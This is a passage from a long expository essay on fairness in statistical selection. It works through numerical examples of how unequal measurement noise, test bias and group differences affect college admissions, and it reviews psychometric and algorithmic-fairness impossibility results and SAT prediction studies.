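The college may know school A better because it has taught A's students for years, knows what A's courses cover, and can tell whether a teacher there praises everybody. To isolate this effect, suppose ability has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 at both schools. The noise has a standard deviation of 5 for applicants from A and 10 for those from B, so reliability is 0.8 for A and 0.5 for B.

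Garg and colleagues found that a college can cancel a known bias but not unequal noise. If the college knows how noisy a score is, it can work out how much weight to give it, but not how lucky a particular applicant was. Applicants with an ability of 70 therefore get an average estimate of 66 if they come from A and 60 if they come from B, even though the college correctly believes that the schools are equally good.

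When c is 60, the cut-offs on the corrected score are 62.5 for A and 70 for B. An applicant with an ability of 70 has a 93% chance of being accepted if they come from A and a 50% chance if they come from B. The college accepts 13.2% of applicants from A and 7.9% from B, although 15.9% of applicants from each school have an ability above 60.

Garg and colleagues define the individual fairness gap at a given ability as the chance of acceptance from A minus the chance from B. They prove that it is zero at every ability only if the applications are equally precise for both groups. (An application's precision is the sum, over its parts, of one divided by the noise variance.) When the college accepts fewer than half of its applicants, the gap favours the group with the more precise applications at every ability above a certain level. For one exam, that level is

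c − (τ_Aτ_B/σ²)(c − μ)

where τ_A and τ_B are the standard deviations of the noise. (Their proposition prints a plus sign before the second term, but their proof gives a minus.) In the example the level is 55. Below it, applicants from B have the better chance, because a noisier exam more often gives a weak applicant a very high score. At an ability of 50, the chances are 2.3% from B and 0.6% from A. Above 55, the gap in favour of A grows to about 44 percentage points near an ability of 68, then shrinks towards zero. The best applicants get in from either school, so the cost of noise falls mainly on good applicants who are not exceptional.

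Better information about A can also hurt applicants from B. Suppose the noise is 10 for both schools at first, the schools send equally many applicants, and the college has places for 7.9% of them, so it accepts 7.9% from each school. If the college then learns to read A's applications better and A's noise falls to 5, more applicants from A get high estimates. The college must raise c to about 61.3 to keep the class the same size, and B's acceptance rate falls to about 5.5%, though B's applicants and their scores haven't changed. Garg and colleagues prove that B's share of places always falls when a selective college gains precision about A alone.

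Dorst and Salow's *Bayesian Injustice* gives an example with letters of recommendation. Two referees each report that their candidate has an 80% chance of completing a graduate programme, compared with 50% for a typical candidate. The committee knows one referee well, so it raises its estimate for that candidate to nearly 80%. It has never heard of the other referee, who may be an excellent judge or a useless one, so it raises its estimate for the second candidate to only about 60%.

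In their numerical example, 100 people from prestigious universities and 100 from ordinary ones apply for 10 places. Both groups have the same distribution of qualifications, with an average of 50%, and the committee's information has a standard deviation of 5 points for the prestigious group and 10 for the other. Of two candidates who each have a 70% chance of completing the programme, the one from a prestigious university has a 73% chance of admission and the one from an ordinary university has a 26% chance. In the median class, eight of the 10 students come from prestigious universities. If qualifications have a standard deviation of 10 points, the college's formulas give nearly the same chances of admission, about 75% and 26%.

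### When most applicants get in

The advantage in acceptance rates reverses if the college accepts most of its applicants. Estimates for B lie closer to the average of 50, so fewer are very high or very low. With c at 40, the college accepts 87% of applicants from A and 92% from B. A reader of Dorst and Salow's post raised this as an objection, since it didn't match his impression of how prestige works. Dorst and Salow replied that they had expected the reversal but wondered whether they could find an uncontroversial example of it.

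Such examples may be hard to find partly because selectors often also expect less of the group they know less well, as another reader suggested. A small difference in average ability can prevent the reversal at almost any acceptance rate. If ability averages 52 at A and 48 at B, and the noise is still 5 at A and 10 at B, B's acceptance rate exceeds A's only when the college accepts more than about 98% of all applicants.

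The first reader explained it differently, saying that applicants partly choose how much a selector learns about them. A weak student avoids the referee who knows her work and asks one who barely remembers her, so an uninformative application is a sign of weakness. Dorst and Salow thought this was a good point but weren't sure how to model it. In the college's model, noise depends only on the school, so applicants can't make such choices.

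Another objection was that a department may care more about finding a few stars than about average quality. This changes the calculation when noise is unequal. Two applicants, one from each school, might both have estimates of 60. The college is less certain about the one from B, so there is about an 8% chance that her ability is above 70, compared with about 1% for the one from A. A department interested only in stars should prefer her. The cut-offs calculated here are instead optimal for a selector who wants the highest expected ability.

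### Ranking applicants by raw score

Many selectors rank applicants by raw score because rules forbid them to consider the group or because they don't know whose scores are noisier. Emelianov, Gast and colleagues compare this practice with the Bayes-optimal one, ranking by the best estimate of ability, in *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit and Differential Variance*. When groups differ only in noise and the selector accepts fewer than half of all applicants, ranking by raw score favours the noisier group, while ranking by the best estimate favours the other. Both effects reverse when the selector accepts more than half.

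In the example with equal averages, if the exam is unbiased and the schools send the same number of applicants, the college can fill the same number of places by accepting everyone with a raw score above 65.8. It then accepts 7.9% of applicants from A and 13.2% from B, the reverse of its rates when it used estimates. The effect on equally able applicants is less simple.

| Ability | From A, using estimates | From B, using estimates | From A, using raw scores | From B, using raw scores |
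|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.6% | 2.3% | 0.1% | 5.7% |
| 60 | 30.9% | 15.9% | 12.3% | 28.1% |
| 70 | 93.3% | 50.0% | 79.9% | 66.2% |
| 80 | 100.0% | 84.1% | 99.8% | 92.2% |

When the college uses raw scores, B has the higher acceptance rate, but an applicant from B with an ability of 70 is less likely to be accepted than an equally able applicant from A. Many of B's extra places go to applicants with abilities of 50 or 60 who scored well by luck. A school's share of places is therefore a poor guide to how the college treats its most able applicants.

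Emelianov and his co-authors also consider a rule that accepts the same share of each group. If the groups differ only in noise, the average ability of the accepted applicants is higher under this rule than under ranking by raw score, except when the selector accepts exactly half of the applicants, where the two methods agree. The average is lower than under ranking by the best estimate. In the example, it is 63.4 with raw scores, 63.9 with equal acceptance rates and 64.0 with estimates.

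### Beyond the bell curve

The disadvantage of a noisier group doesn't depend on normal distributions. *Statistical Discrimination and Statistical Informativeness* (Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues, 2022) considers firms that assign each worker to the task where they expect her to produce the most, and pay her that expected amount. Two groups have the same distribution of skills but different observable traits, such as test scores and references. The paper uses the statistician David Blackwell's theorem from the early 1950s to show that one group's average pay is lower at some firms and higher at none exactly when its traits are less informative about skill. If neither group's traits are more informative overall, some firms pay one group more on average and other firms pay the other more. The result concerns average pay, so the noisier group can still have a higher acceptance rate at a college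 that takes nearly everyone.

It is harder to show that unequal noise drives real employers' decisions. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (Braun, Bushnell and colleagues, 2026) starts from a model in which all groups are equally productive, but employers' subjective impressions are less precise for minority applicants. Tests and certificates are equally precise for everyone, so the model predicts smaller gaps between groups where employers can rely on them.

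In 2016 and 2017, researchers sent 36,880 applications from fictitious new graduates to 9,220 American job advertisements, assigning names and qualifications at random. The callback rate for Black men was lower than for White men with equivalent applications, by 5.1 percentage points in management jobs and 1.7 points in office and administrative jobs. In jobs where employers can rely on verifiable criteria, the gap between White men and other applicants narrowed by 4.1 points when applications listed a sales internship and by 3.7 points when they listed programming and data skills. The same credentials did not narrow the gap in jobs that depend more on subjective judgment.

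This pattern fits the model, but unequal noise is only one possible cause. Better information also shrinks a gap caused by different group averages, as Aigner and Cain argued, so credentials could narrow the gap even if employers judged every group with equal precision. Braun and her co-authors acknowledge that their comparisons between occupations cannot separate the effect of their proposed mechanism from that of job complexity.

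## Can one test treat equal scores and equal abilities alike?

In the 2010s, computer scientists began proving theorems about the conflict between treating equal scores alike and treating equal abilities alike, but psychologists had worked out much of it by 1976. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination by employers and by universities that receive federal money, and people immediately asked whether selection tests broke the law. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019) describes the decade of research that followed. Psychologists looked for a formula that would show whether a test was fair, and they found several that gave conflicting answers.

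### Two regressions, two verdicts

In *Test Bias*, Cleary (1966) called a test biased for a group if it led to "consistent nonzero errors of prediction" for the group's members. Suppose a college fits one line to all its students' scores and later grades and uses it to predict applicants' grades. If students from one school regularly do better than predicted, the test is biased against them in Cleary's sense. Her rule therefore requires the regression of performance on score to be the same in every group, so that people with equal scores perform equally well on average, whatever their group. She applied the rule to the SAT at three integrated colleges and found little evidence of bias.

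Regressing scores on performance in the same data gives another line, which shows the average score of people at each level of performance. According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, the psychologist Robert Thorndike mentioned this reverse regression almost as an aside in 1971, and Richard Darlington built a fairness criterion on it the same year. While Cleary's line compares students with equal scores, the reverse line compares students who did equally well in college, which is as close as a college can get to comparing students of equal ability.

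An invented class of 16 students shows how the two comparisons can disagree.

| School | Test score | Later performance | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 70 | 3 |
| A | 70 | 50 | 1 |
| A | 50 | 70 | 1 |
| A | 50 | 50 | 3 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 3 |
| B | 50 | 30 | 1 |
| B | 30 | 50 | 1 |
| B | 30 | 30 | 3 |

Eight students scored 50, and a line fitted to the whole class predicts a performance of 50 for each of them. The four from A actually average 55 and the four from B average 45, so the test favours B by Cleary's rule.

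Eight students also had a college performance of 50. The four from A had an average test score of 55 and the four from B had an average of 45, so by the reverse regression the test favours A.

Both calculations are correct. The schools average 60 and 40 on both the test and later performance, and neither measure predicts the other perfectly. Among students who scored 50, those from A are below their school's average and probably had some bad luck, so they tend to do better later, while those from B are above their school's average and tend to do worse. The same reasoning applies if we start from later performance and look back at the scores.

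Borsboom and colleagues point out that this affects how psychologists interpret their data. When minority students do worse in college than their scores predict, researchers have often concluded that the test is biased against the majority. Reversing the regression on the same data might suggest bias against the minority instead.

Darlington made the disagreement precise by rewriting the rival rules as statements about correlations. Suppose that group membership has a correlation of 0.2 with later performance, and that the test has a correlation of 0.5 with performance. If the variables are jointly normal, the rules require different correlations between group membership and test score:

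- Cleary's rule requires 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4.
- The reverse regression requires 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.
- A rule proposed by Thorndike requires 0.2.
- A rule that scores must be unrelated to group requires 0.

The less accurately a test predicts performance, the larger the score difference between groups must be for the test to count as fair under Cleary's rule, and the smaller it must be under the reverse regression. The first three rules agree only if the test predicts performance perfectly or performance is unrelated to group.

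Thorndike thought a college should accept students from each group in proportion to the number who would succeed. The class of 16 meets this standard with a cut-off of 50, because the college accepts eight students from A and four from B, and the same numbers from each school reached a performance of 50. The class still fails both regression rules, in opposite directions. Darlington saw Thorndike's rule as a midpoint between those two and warned that "a compromise may end up satisfying nobody".

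In 1973 Nancy Cole proposed that applicants who would succeed should have the same chance of acceptance in every group. Hutchinson and Mitchell find that psychologists' work on such criteria seems to have stopped soon after a journal devoted a whole issue to them in 1976, and Cole later called the results disappointing. Computer scientists introduced the same criterion in 2016 under the name "equality of opportunity".

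### Why an unbiased test fails Cleary's rule

Later performance is an imperfect measure of ability, since grades depend on luck and on the people who award them. Psychologists who work on measurement invariance instead define bias in terms of ability itself, and require equally able people to have the same distribution of scores in every group. When scores rise linearly with ability, the bias, the points added by each extra unit of ability, and the noise must all be equal across groups.

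A weaker version, scalar invariance, does not require the noise to be the same in every group. Equally able people then have the same average score whatever their group, but their scores may vary more in one group than in another. If a college uses a cut-off, equally able applicants from different groups can therefore still have different chances of reaching it.

Predictive invariance instead requires that, at every score, later performance has the same distribution in each group. The lines that predict performance from scores must therefore have the same intercept and slope in each group, and performance must vary equally around them.

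Roger Millsap, a psychologist at Arizona State University, proved in the 1990s that a test with one of the two properties generally lacks the other when the test and the performance measure both reflect a single underlying ability. The only exceptions are what Borsboom and colleagues call "some esoteric situations".

This is because, in the normal model, applicants with equal scores on a noisy exam have the same expected ability only if Δb equals (τ²/σ²)Δμ. An unbiased exam meets this bias condition only if the schools' averages are equal. The same condition applies to expected performance if performance is ability plus separate luck that averages zero, because applicants with a given score then have an expected performance equal to their expected ability.

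In the example with averages of 52 and 48 and a reliability of 0.5, an unbiased exam therefore fails Cleary's rule, but an exam that gives everyone in group A 4 extra points passes it.

Millsap noticed that a test publisher could deliberately make an exam "unbiased" in Cleary's sense by adding questions that are biased against the lower-scoring group, such as a few about regattas. Borsboom and colleagues consider this a strong reason not to define bias by prediction.

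Biased grades can have the same effect. On the unbiased exam, applicants from A go on to do 2 points better, on average, than applicants from B with the same score. If lecturers mark everyone from A 2 points too low, the grades no longer show this difference, and the exam passes Cleary's rule.

Equal averages don't guarantee both properties either. Olivera Aguilar (2010), in *A Study of Statistical Power and Type I Errors*, a thesis that Millsap supervised, explains that a measurement-invariant test predicts with the same slope in both groups only if ability is equally spread out in both. In the college's model, the slope is the reliability, r, which rises with the spread of ability. If abilities at A are more spread out, the college should trust a high score from A more than the same score from B, even if the exam and the schools' averages are identical.

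According to Borsboom and colleagues, psychologists missed the conflict for years because they treated later performance as if it were the ability itself, and because they assumed that if one regression was the same in every group, the reverse one must be too. The class of 16 shows why the second assumption fails. If the lecturers added 10 points to the performance of everyone from B, students with equal scores would have equal average performance, but in the reverse regression, students from B would now score 15 points below students from A who performed equally well, instead of 10.

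### Can the two regressions reveal a bias?

In *Group Differences in Regression Intercepts* (1998), Millsap proved that the regression lines for two groups can differ in height even when neither the test nor the performance measure is biased. In that case, if the slopes are equal, the group with the higher average ability has the higher line in both regressions, as school A does in the class of 16. The unbiased model can therefore be ruled out if a group has higher averages on both measures but a lower line in one of the regressions.

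He tried this on a data set of 12,424 real examinees, and the higher-scoring group had the higher line in both directions, as the unbiased model predicts. In another data set, of 68,766 examinees, the higher-scoring group had the higher line in one direction and the lower line in the other, and the unbiased model did not fit.

Passing this check is weak evidence that a test is unbiased. Olivera Aguilar simulated data with one test and one performance measure, then fitted a model that assumed no bias. In one set of simulations, average ability differed by 0.3 units, and the test gave the more able group a further 0.2, about a quarter of a standard deviation of test scores. The usual test of fit rejected the false model in only about 5% of samples, which is how often it would reject a true one, and it did no better with samples of 20,000 than with samples of 50.

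The fitted model can reproduce the biased data by attributing the whole difference in scores to ability, which makes the estimated ability gap 0.5 instead of 0.3. Matching the remaining figures then requires the test's noise to have a variance of about −0.12, but a real variance cannot be negative. Olivera Aguilar suggests treating a negative variance as a warning of bias. In samples of 500, this warning appeared for 83% of the biased data sets and about 4% of the unbiased ones.

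In the normal model, a negative estimate of the noise variance warns of bias only when the bias is large enough to reverse the order of the two groups' prediction lines. In Olivera Aguilar's simulations, σ² is 0.5 and τ² is 0.21, so the lines would coincide at a bias of (0.21/0.5) × 0.3, or about 0.13. In a very large sample, a bias of 0.1 in favour of the more able group would produce no warning. Her simulations with two tests detected bias more often.

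### Equal chances at each ability, unequal rates overall

Suppose the college gives up on predictive invariance. It uses an unbiased exam, ignores schools and accepts everyone who scores at least 70. If the exam is equally noisy for both schools, equally able applicants now have the same chance of acceptance. For example, an applicant from either school with an ability of 70 has a 50% chance.

The college still makes mistakes at different rates for the two schools. The table uses the averages of 52 and 48 again, with standard deviations of 10 for both ability and noise, and counts an applicant as suitable if her ability is above 60.

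| Rate | School A | School B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants whom the college accepts (sensitivity) | 34% | 31% |
| Accepted applicants who are suitable (positive predictive value) | 71% | 60% |
| Unsuitable applicants whom the college rejects (specificity) | 96% | 97% |
| Rejected applicants who are unsuitable (negative predictive value) | 84% | 92% |

Borsboom and colleagues call a procedure selection invariant if its sensitivity, specificity, positive predictive value and negative predictive value are the same in every group. They prove that an unbiased test with one cut-off cannot be selection invariant if the groups differ in average ability but have the same spread of ability. The group with the higher average always has the higher sensitivity and positive predictive value, and the other group has the higher specificity and negative predictive value. Several colleagues they asked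 had expected an unbiased test to guarantee equal rates.

At each level of ability, the chance of a mistake is the same in both groups. Their overall error rates differ because the groups have different shares of people at each level. In the paper's example, everyone is suitable and has an ability of either 1 or 2. The test accepts people who score above zero, and its noise has a standard deviation of 1. It wrongly rejects about 16% of people with an ability of 1 and 2% of those with an ability of 2, whatever their group.

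In the lower group, 80% of people have an ability of 1, so the test wrongly rejects 0.8 × 16% + 0.2 × 2%, or about 13% of the group. In the higher group, only 20% have an ability of 1, so the test wrongly rejects 0.2 × 16% + 0.8 × 2%, or about 5%. The lower group's rate is higher because more of its suitable members are close to the bar, where bad luck can make them fail. This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a relation that holds within every subgroup changes or disappears when the subgroups are combined.

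Positive predictive value differs for another reason. An applicant from B who scores above 70 is further above her school's average than one from A with the same score, so her score probably owes more to luck. A larger share of B's accepted applicants are therefore unsuitable.

*Measurement Invariance, Selection Invariance, and Fair Selection Revisited* (Heesen and Romeijn, 2022) corrects and generalises results in the 2008 paper. The result for sensitivity with equal spreads is easy to confirm. If a school's average rises, its suitable applicants move further above the bar, where each has a better chance of acceptance, so a larger share of them get in.

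To see how large these differences could be, Borsboom and colleagues simulated two groups of equal size whose average abilities differed by one standard deviation. They selected the top 5% or the top 25% of the combined pool by test score, and counted a person as suitable if their ability was in the same top share. The test's reliability in the combined pool ranged from 0.70 to perfect.

With an imperfect test, sensitivity differed between the groups by 5 to 10 percentage points, and this gap hardly changed with the test's reliability. The gap in positive predictive value grew quickly as reliability fell, reaching 20 points. The gaps in specificity and negative predictive value were smaller and became serious only when the test accepted 25% of candidates.

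A test with a published reliability of 0.95 can still have this problem, because reliability depends on who takes the test, and applicants to one college vary less in ability than the general population. If the noise has a standard deviation of 5 and ability has a standard deviation of 20 in the population, the test's reliability is 0.94. Among applicants whose abilities have a standard deviation of 10, it is 0.80.

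The college could equalise sensitivity by lowering the cut-off for B. Equally able applicants would then have different chances of admission, and B's positive predictive value, which is already the lower of the two, would fall further.

### How far apart are two people with the same score?

The rates depend on where the cut-off falls. Sočan works without a cut-off and asks how much the expected trait differs between two people with the same total score. He assumes scalar invariance and calls one group the reference group, R, and the other the focal group, F. The focal person's expected trait level minus the reference person's is

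κ_F(1 − ω_F) + (ω_F − ω_R)C

Here κ_F is the focal group's average trait level, on a scale where the reference group's average is zero. The total score's reliability (McDonald's omega) is ω_F in the focal group and ω_R in the reference group. C is the score that both people obtained, converted to the trait scale so that the reference group's average score becomes zero.

The first term is the gap in estimated ability between applicants with equal scores on an unbiased exam, which is (1 − r)Δμ in other notation. The second term appears when the score is more reliable in one group. It grows as the score moves away from the reference group's average, because estimates follow the score more closely in the group where it is more reliable.

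In Sočan's reanalysis of the resilience scale, the focal group was people with more education, who averaged 0.342 standard deviations higher than people with less education. The reliabilities were .788 for the more educated group and .840 for the less educated group. At the less educated group's average score, C is zero and the gap is 0.342 × 0.212, or about 0.07 standard deviations in favour of the more educated person. Each additional unit of C reduces the gap by 0.052. The gap reaches zero when C is about 1.4, at a score of 32.8 out of 40, and the order of the two groups reverses above that score.

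Sočan tentatively treats gaps below 0.2 standard deviations as negligible. On this scale, only people who scored 12 or lower had larger gaps. He concludes that the problem may often be small if the test is reliable.

His optimism is compatible with the large differences in the 2008 simulations, where the groups were a standard deviation apart, about three times as far apart as the education groups. With that difference and a reliability of 0.7 in each group, Sočan's formula gives a gap of 0.3. A cut-off also makes small gaps matter more. A counsellor can ignore a difference of 0.07 in expected resilience, but a college with a cut-off may accept one applicant and reject another because of it.

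He also thinks it unlikely that people with equal scores on a biased test would have equal expected trait levels, since the properties of the test and the groups would have to line up exactly. They do line up in the college example, where the bias is 4 points.

### A fixed total of unfairness

In 2016 Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar impossibility for programs that predict a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether an applicant will graduate. Unless the predictions are perfect or the groups have equal graduation rates, no program can meet three requirements at once. The first is calibration within groups, which means, for example, that in each group 70% of the people given a 70% chance of graduating do graduate. The two balance requirements are that the average prediction must be the same in each group for people who will graduate, and also for people who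 won't.

Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, show how much unfairness must remain. They assume that predictions are correct on average for everyone who receives them, taking both groups together. Two kinds of gap can then arise between groups. Miscalibration is a difference in outcomes between people with the same prediction, and imbalance is a difference in predictions between people with the same outcome. With each gap weighted by how common that prediction or outcome is and how evenly it mixes the two groups, the identity is

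total miscalibration + total imbalance = mean squared error × D

D is the first group's share of the people with a positive outcome minus its share of those with a negative one. (The exact weight is the share of all people who have that prediction or outcome, times p(1 − p), where p is the first group's share among them.)

An invented exam with only two results, high and low, illustrates the identity. Each of two schools has 50 applicants. At both schools, 80% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified ones get a high result, so the exam is measurement invariant.

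| School | High, qualified | High, unqualified | Low, qualified | Low, unqualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 4 | 6 | 16 |
| B | 16 | 6 | 4 | 24 |

A program that ignores schools predicts an 80% chance of being qualified after a high score and 20% after a low one. Qualified applicants get the same average prediction whichever school they attended, and so do unqualified applicants, so there is no imbalance. But 86% of school A's high scorers are qualified, compared with 73% of school B's. Among low scorers, the figures are 27% and 14%, so the outcome gap is 13 percentage points at each prediction.

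A program that is given each applicant's school can predict 86%, 73%, 27% and 14% instead. These predictions are also calibrated within each school, but a qualified applicant from A now gets an average prediction of 74%, while one from B gets 61%. The gap is again 13 points, and it is just as large for unqualified applicants.

Using the school reduces the mean squared error from 0.160 to 0.156. School A has 60% of the qualified applicants and 40% of the unqualified ones, so D is 0.2. The total on the right of the identity falls only from 0.0320 to 0.0312. Using the school has therefore turned nearly all the unfairness between people with equal predictions into unfairness between equally qualified people.

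The theorem of Kleinberg and his co-authors follows. If a program met all three requirements, the left side would be zero, so the right side would have to be zero too. Then either the mean squared error is zero and the predictions are perfect, or D is zero and the groups have equal rates.

Elzayn and Goldin tested the identity on four standard data sets, including one of criminal defendants in Florida that researchers use to predict reoffending. When they gave the programs more information, errors fell and the total of the two kinds of unfairness shrank as the identity predicts. The existing methods they tried for making programs fairer tended to reduce one kind of unfairness and increase the other. These methods often made predictions less accurate too, which increased the total.

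Elzayn and Goldin conclude that accuracy and fairness are complements when the outcome is yes or no. This is true when the gaps between groups are added together, but gaps in opposite directions then cancel out. A program that favours one group among qualified applicants and the other among unqualified applicants could have a small total gap and still treat many people unequally. Elzayn and Goldin acknowledge this and do not claim that such offsets are ethically acceptable.

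### When the outcome is a matter of degree

The impossibility has exceptions when the outcome is a number rather than a yes or no, as ability is in the college's model. Elzayn and Goldin give an example in which the outcome is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The program's only input is whether the outcome is above or below one half, so it predicts 0.75 or 0.25. People in the upper half have a 90% chance of belonging to group 1, and people in the lower half have a 10% chance. Within each half, group membership is unrelated to the outcome.

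Outcomes average 0.7 in group 1 and 0.3 in group 0, and the predictions are far from perfect. Still, neither kind of unfairness occurs, because people with the same prediction have the same average outcome in both groups, and people with the same outcome always have the same prediction.

The example works because the program's information is coarse but unaffected by luck, and because the groups differ only in how many members they have in each half. In the general identity, the right side is replaced by the covariance, across outcomes, between group 1's share and the average prediction error. Within each half of the example, errors average zero and group 1's share is constant, so the covariance is zero. The link with accuracy is also looser than for yes-or-no outcomes, and a more accurate program can sometimes have a larger total.

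They then prove that two extra conditions bring the impossibility back:

- As the outcome rises, one group's share of the people with that outcome never changes direction. It may rise or stay level throughout, or fall or stay level throughout.
- Between any two outcomes, the average prediction changes by no more than the outcome itself does.

If the conditions on shares and predictions both hold, a program can avoid every gap only if its predictions are perfect or group membership is unrelated to the outcome. The example meets the condition on shares, since group 1's share only goes up, but fails the one on predictions because the prediction jumps from 0.25 to 0.75 as the outcome passes one half.

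In the normal model, the outcome is ability and the prediction is the fully informed college's estimate. School A's share of the applicants with ability θ is p(θ). When both schools have the same spread of abilities and A has the higher average, this share keeps rising as θ increases, so the condition on shares always holds.

For the condition on predictions, consider everyone with ability θ, whichever school they attended. Their average estimate is

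rθ + (1 − r)(μ_B + Δμ p(θ))

As θ rises by a point, the estimate rises by r directly, and by a little more because a larger share of the applicants now come from A. The slope is

r + (1 − r)(Δμ²/σ²) p(1 − p)

The product p(1 − p) is largest, at one quarter, when applicants from the two schools are equally common at that ability. The slope is therefore at most r + (1 − r)Δμ²/(4σ²). This bound is at most 1, and both conditions hold, whenever the schools' averages differ by no more than two standard deviations of ability (Δμ ≤ 2σ). With averages of 52 and 48 and a standard deviation of 10, the difference is 0.4 standard deviations, and the slope is never above 0.52.

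The same limit is enough for a college that ignores schools and makes its best estimate of ability from an unbiased exam. The college gives the same estimate to applicants with equal scores and, on average, to applicants with equal ability. But among applicants with the same estimate, those from school A are more able on average than those from school B.

If the schools' averages differ by more than two standard deviations, Elzayn and Goldin's theorem does not cover the fully informed college, but the conflict remains. The college's estimates are still correct on average within each school, and equally able applicants from different schools still get estimates that differ on average by (1 − r)Δμ, a gap that grows with the difference between the schools' averages.

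## How large are bias, noise and group differences in practice?

To apply the model to its own applicants, a college needs to know the exam's reliability (r), the difference in average ability between the schools (Δμ), and the difference in bias (Δb). Reliability is the easiest to estimate. If applicants take two equally noisy versions of the exam, with independent luck on each, the correlation between their two scores within a school equals r. The estimate is too high if something like a headache affects an applicant's scores on both versions. It is too low if the college tests only the students it enrolled, because their abilities vary less than those of its applicants.

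The difference between two groups' average scores gives only the sum of Δμ and Δb. Marini, Westrick and colleagues (2019), in *Differential Validity and Prediction of the SAT*, studied 223,858 students at 171 American colleges for the College Board, which owns the SAT. White students averaged 130 points more than Black students on the two sections combined, and men averaged 50 points more than women. All these students had enrolled in college, so the gaps among applicants may differ.

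Researchers need evidence other than the total score to separate bias from differences in ability. They have used later performance, comparisons between parts of a test and, for automated scoring, comparisons of the scores given to the same application under different names.

### What later performance can reveal

Becker's outcome test compares how well accepted candidates from different groups do later. With a single raw cut-off, candidates right at the bar have equal scores, so comparing them measures the gap in expected ability at equal scores. When the exam favours school A by Δb and A also has the higher average, candidates from B at the cut-off outperform those from A by

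rΔb − (1−r)Δμ

With averages of 60 and 50 and a reliability of 0.8, the result depends on the bias as follows.

| Points the exam takes from everyone at B | B's lead over A at equal scores |
|---|---|
| 0 | −2 |
| 1 | −1.2 |
| 2.5 | 0 |
| 5 | +2 |

Among candidates with equal scores, B's still perform worse later than A's when the exam lowers each B candidate's score by one point. The two groups perform equally well only when the bias is (τ²/σ²)Δμ, which is 2.5 points here. A finding of no difference therefore doesn't show that a test is unbiased. But if the group with the lower average does better at equal scores, the exam must be biased against it, provided that later performance is a fair measure of ability.

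The test works best when the groups have the same average. Arbuzov calculates the result for a population in which the median candidate has a 5% chance of success and a biased selection process admits the top 10%. Accepted candidates from the disfavoured group have an average 34% chance of success, compared with 18% for those from the favoured group. He also cites a study of early-stage investment which found that, among start-ups one male investor had shown interest in, those led by women outperformed those led by men.

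Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues (2025) applied similar reasoning to the SAT and ACT in *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges*, using the records of 14,620 students who entered several of America's most selective colleges between 2017 and 2023.

No disadvantaged group earned higher first-year grades than its SAT scores predicted. At a score of 1400, students from less advantaged high schools had averages 0.03 points lower than other students on a scale from 0 to 4, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The gap was 0.04 points for low-income students, 0.07 for students whose parents had not been to college, and 0.11, or nearly a quarter of a standard deviation, for students from underrepresented minorities. Minority students were also about 10 percentage points more likely to get at least one grade of C+ or lower.

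Friedman and his co-authors conclude that the scores have no "calibration bias" against disadvantaged students. This is well supported as a claim about prediction, since a college that used one prediction line for everybody would not underestimate these groups' grades, but it doesn't show whether equally able students get equal scores. Suppose students from less advantaged schools average 100 points lower in ability and the test has a reliability of 0.9. If the test also lowered each of their scores by 11 points, students with equal scores would earn equal grades on average, whichever type of school they came from. The study could not have detected a bias of that size, because the standard error of its estimate for these schools, 0.026 grade points, is equivalent to about 25 SAT points.

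Selection can also distort the relation between scores and grades, as Friedman and colleagues acknowledge, because someone with a low score gets into such a college only if something else in the application is impressive. Their comparison between groups is still valid if these other strengths are related to scores in the same way in every group, but the records of enrolled students can't show whether they are.

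### Who does better than predicted?

The College Board study covers a much wider range of colleges. For each college, Marini and colleagues fitted a line that predicted first-year grades from SAT scores, from high-school grades or from both. They then averaged the errors within each group. The table shows these averages in grade points, and a positive number means that students did better than predicted.

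| Students | Number | Error using the SAT | Error using school grades | Error using both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 126,778 | +0.12 | +0.06 | +0.09 |
| Men | 97,080 | −0.16 | −0.08 | −0.11 |
| Asian | 25,209 | +0.02 | +0.08 | +0.03 |
| Black | 16,004 | −0.13 | −0.18 | −0.10 |
| Hispanic | 47,175 | −0.04 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| White | 122,750 | +0.04 | +0.05 | +0.03 |
| Parents without a high-school diploma | 12,850 | −0.04 | −0.15 | −0.04 |
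| A parent with a graduate degree | 63,539 | +0.03 | +0.09 | +0.04 |

First-year grades had a standard deviation of 0.81, so most of these errors are small. With both predictors, only one group, the 319 Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander students, had an average error of more than 0.2 standard deviations, the conventional threshold for a small effect.

*High-Stakes Testing Case Study* (Culpepper, Aguinis and colleagues, 2019) lists several earlier studies in which tests predicted higher college grades than ethnic minority students earned, including a 2016 study by Herman Aguinis and two co-authors. In other studies, tests predicted lower grades than women earned.

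Colleges that drop the SAT and rely on school grades make larger errors for Black and Hispanic students and for students whose parents have little education. In the model, this could happen because grades are a noisier measure of ability, or because these students' schools mark more generously.

Noise in the SAT probably explains little of the difference in prediction errors between Black and White students. If the SAT were unbiased, with a reliability of 0.9 within each group, the 130-point difference in average scores would leave a gap of 13 points in expected ability between Black and White students with the same score. Even if 100 points of ability corresponded to a quarter of a grade point, that gap would account for only about 0.03 of the 0.17 grade-point difference between the errors in the SAT column.

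Two other explanations are consistent with the model. The SAT may favour Black students, or grades may depend on something besides the ability it measures. Marini and her co-authors mention several such factors, including the quality of early schooling, how well students adjust to college, and stricter grading in some courses than in others. A college that used the outcome test to look for bias in the SAT would also be measuring all of these.

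The results for women are also hard to interpret. Men have higher average SAT scores, so if the test were unbiased and grades measured the same ability, men should earn slightly higher grades than women with the same scores. Instead, women's grades are higher by more than a quarter of a grade point. The SAT may be biased against women, but women may also take courses with more lenient grading, or grades may reward regular work that a three-hour exam does not measure.

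Scores also track grades less closely in some groups. The correlation between SAT scores and first-year college grades was 0.50 for White students and 0.44 for Black students, after a correction for the narrower range of scores among enrolled students. The test could be noisier for Black students, which would matter a great deal in the college's model, or their grades could be noisier, since those grades varied more (a standard deviation of 0.88, compared with 0.78 for White students).

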